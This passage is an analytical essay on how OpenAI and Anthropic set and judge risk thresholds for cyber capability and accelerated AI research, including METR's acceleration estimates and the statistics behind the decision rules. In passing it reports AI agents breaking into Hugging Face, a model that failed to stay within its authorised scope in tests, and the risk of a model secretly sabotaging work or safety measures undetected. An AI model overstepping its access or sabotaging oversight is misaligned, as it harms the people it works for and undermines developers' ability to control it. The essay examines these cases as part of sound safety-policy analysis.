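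According to Reuters, OpenAI said on August 7 that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. It gave Astra and the July incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face as its two reasons for urgency. The incident is evidence about OpenAI's control of its models, but it doesn't measure Astra's skill. On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level and limited access to its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

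OpenAI made the designation 25 days after the first warning, but it applied some restrictions immediately, which is how alert and action thresholds are meant to work. Its actions during those 25 days matter more than the label, because the risk during development didn't depend on when the company felt certain. Under a framework that required safeguards only at a confirmed level, they would have come too late.

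The next decision concerned a model's behaviour more than its ability. The Wall Street Journal reported, in a story carried by Reuters on September 28, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. That could mean it failed in one run out of ten or one in ten thousand, and the right response depends on how often it failed and what it did when it overstepped. Fairly weak evidence can justify a delay because a delay is easy to reverse, but a handful of clean runs wouldn't be enough to justify releasing the model later.

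### When the models pass the tests

Many capability tests can only rule a danger out. A developer chooses tasks that any dangerous model should be able to do, so a model that fails them isn't dangerous in that way. The developer learns much less if the model passes. For example, a model that can explain all the beginners' laboratory tasks needed to make a weapon may still be unable to guide someone through the whole process.

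Tests of this kind work well for weak models but stop working once models pass them. Anthropic reached that point with AI research and development (R&D). In February 2026, it wrote that ruling out its AI R&D threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but it also published a report on the risk that the model might secretly sabotage work or safety measures, written to the standard required for a model above the threshold. In the report, it put that risk at "very low but not negligible". Anthropic said it had committed to such reports to avoid relying on difficult judgements about ability.

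When a developer can no longer measure whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, it is sensible to assume the model has crossed it and ask whether the safeguards would be good enough. The uncertainty then shifts to whether the model would sabotage its developer and whether anyone would notice, which is hardly easier to test.

Anthropic has also continued to make judgements about ability. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, because it differs only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still has several of the weaknesses that led to the same conclusion about that model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 says that the earlier judgement was itself made "with some uncertainty". As Raman and colleagues pointed out, small increases can add up when each model is compared only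 with the last. Using a fixed reference model or stating a margin for the total change would guard against this.

Uncertainty can also change a rating directly. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", and gave increased uncertainty as the reason. A chart of these ratings would show a rise in risk, but readers couldn't tell from it that the rise came from greater uncertainty.

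Outsiders have been more critical of the loss of hard tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the decision to release that model but argued that the process behind the decision was breaking down. Five months later, in *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi complained that the autonomy tests were fully saturated and that Anthropic was "going on vibes". The second complaint is a little unfair, since the company also tracks an index of its models' overall ability, though that index raises statistical problems.

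### Anthropic's test for a doubling of progress

Version 3.4 treats the AI R&D threshold as met in either of two cases. In one, models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In the other, progress in AI has dramatically accelerated, which requires two things:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the normal rate. "Normal" means both the rate it would expect and the fastest extended rate it has seen without significant help from AI.
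- It is plausible that the doubling is substantially due to the automation of research or engineering, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling progress is different from doubling the productivity of researchers, because twice the effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the results.

To measure progress, Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number for each model. It fits a line to the scores of its best models over time and compares slopes:

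acceleration = points per year since a chosen date / points per year before it

In the spring of 2026, the older trend, based on eight models, rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that trend, or roughly five months ahead of it. If this was a single jump and progress then continued at the old rate, a year that included the jump would show 13.6 + 5.8 = 19.4 points of progress, 1.4 times the normal amount, even though the rate of progress had not permanently increased.

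That is why the Opus 5.5 card refers to a "sustained" acceleration. The policy requires the normal rate to come from at least three generations of models, but it doesn't say how long the faster pace has to last. That length of time matters a great deal when each model provides one data point. Suppose the pace has doubled to 27.2 points a year, and models typically scatter by 2 points around the trend. Even if Anthropic knew the normal rate exactly, three models spread over six months would give a 95% interval for the new pace of about 1.2 to 2.8 times that rate. Five models spread over a year would narrow it to about 1.6 to 2.4 times. A developer who waited until the whole interval lay above 2 would probably wait for years, or until progress had gone well past double the normal rate.

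In September, the card reported that internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" and that external testing was consistent with this. The external evidence was limited because METR had ten working days of access and used five tasks for its capability tests. METR also stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. As with version C, failing to show a change didn't prove that there was none.

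### What METR found inside Anthropic

Six weeks later METR had a much better measurement, having spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data, interviews and the scores of unreleased models. It estimated that the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* After allowing for sources of uncertainty beyond the noise in the index, METR put the true acceleration between 1.3 and 3.

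Whether this crosses a threshold of 2 depends on a rule that the policy doesn't contain:

| Possible rule | Relevant figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The whole interval must lie above 2 | 1.5 | Not crossed |
| The estimate must be above 2 | 1.9 | Narrowly not crossed |
| The whole interval must lie below 2 to rule it out | 2.8 | Not ruled out |

The last rule is closest to the one Anthropic used to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. If the error is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale and the developer has no other information, the true figure has about a 40% chance of being above 2. By the cost rule, Anthropic should then respond if a missed crossing would be more than 1.5 times as bad as a needless response.

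Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic has to obtain a full outside review of any risk report that covers the model and is heavily redacted. This is a fairly small burden, and a 40% chance that the model has crossed seems more than enough to justify it. A much larger burden applies if Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Using a single threshold for both responses gives Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model has probably crossed it, and separate thresholds would remove some of that pressure.

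Some of the apparent acceleration in the published estimates over a few weeks comes from adding missing data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, lists at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 card, about 1.7 in the later Haiku 5.5 card and then 1.9 from METR. METR attributes the gap between its figure and the Haiku card's to the unreleased models it included, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). An index of released models always lacks its newest points, much as the latest month of incident data lacks its late reports.

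The estimate also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with growth from March 2024 to October 2025, but warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the proper baseline were 10% faster, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to 1.7. The index may also exaggerate real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. METR noted that the estimate could instead be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

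Attributing the acceleration to AI is harder still, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but this estimate is also very uncertain. In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the company by as much.

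The policy requires only that AI is plausibly a substantial cause of the acceleration, and METR's estimate easily satisfies that. The card's phrase "AI-attributable 2× acceleration" could be read more strictly, to mean that AI alone must add a full doubling. If 80% of the extra progress comes from AI, then at a total pace of 1.9 times the baseline, AI contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9. The stricter reading would require a total pace of 2.25.

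People who know the evidence disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that it has. She works at METR but took no part in the study and didn't see the unredacted text. She also quotes Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, in which the company says it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the earlier models of July 15. It concludes, as Anthropic did, that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but also that they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

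These two judgements are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

Readers can't check much of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving other developers a roadmap. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, and promised a report on how the company measures up to its own policy.

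### Judgement or fixed rules

Anthropic has given the fullest defence of relying on judgement rather than on tests specified in advance. When it abandoned such tests in 2024, it argued that they may miss new dangers or be stricter than the real threshold requires, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. In its current policy, Anthropic adds that nobody can yet say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so developers should make a strong argument for safety and let others examine it. It acknowledges the main drawback, which is that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

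Much of this is right. A rule written in 2023 around one benchmark would be useless now that models have saturated it, and the sixfold buffer implied more precision than anyone could achieve. Applying a significance test to a bad indicator would make a bad decision look rigorous without improving it.

Independent assessors mostly object that the frameworks require little once their rules are removed. In 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%, and they commonly lacked a quantitative limit on acceptable risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, finds its structure more sensible than before. But it says the sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure OpenAI has to be that they work, which makes the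 framework less of a commitment. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objects that the framework covers only named and measurable dangers. It would therefore exclude risks that nobody can measure yet, which are the most uncertain.

The first version of Anthropic's policy also committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, on the grounds that a pause by one careful developer could leave the least careful ones in the lead. As a result, a finding of danger now leads less directly to a particular response.

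Developers' discretion is most dangerous when they already know the results. Anthropic revised its acceleration criterion twice in the five months after introducing it. Version 3.0 defined the criterion as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that this meant progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Under version 3.4, in July, the threshold isn't crossed if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend gives no sign of the runaway improvement the threshold is meant to catch. The argument is reasonable, but under this definition AI could be doing most of the research without crossing the threshold if other sources of progress were declining.

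Each revision may have been an honest attempt to define something difficult, but outsiders can't tell an honest clarification from a convenient one, particularly while the measured acceleration is approaching the limit. Anthropic could keep its discretion and reduce suspicion by deciding in advance which models enter the index, which years form the baseline, and what probability of a doubling triggers an outside review. When it changes the definition, it could publish the result under both the old and new versions, as METR did with its different ways of counting cheating.
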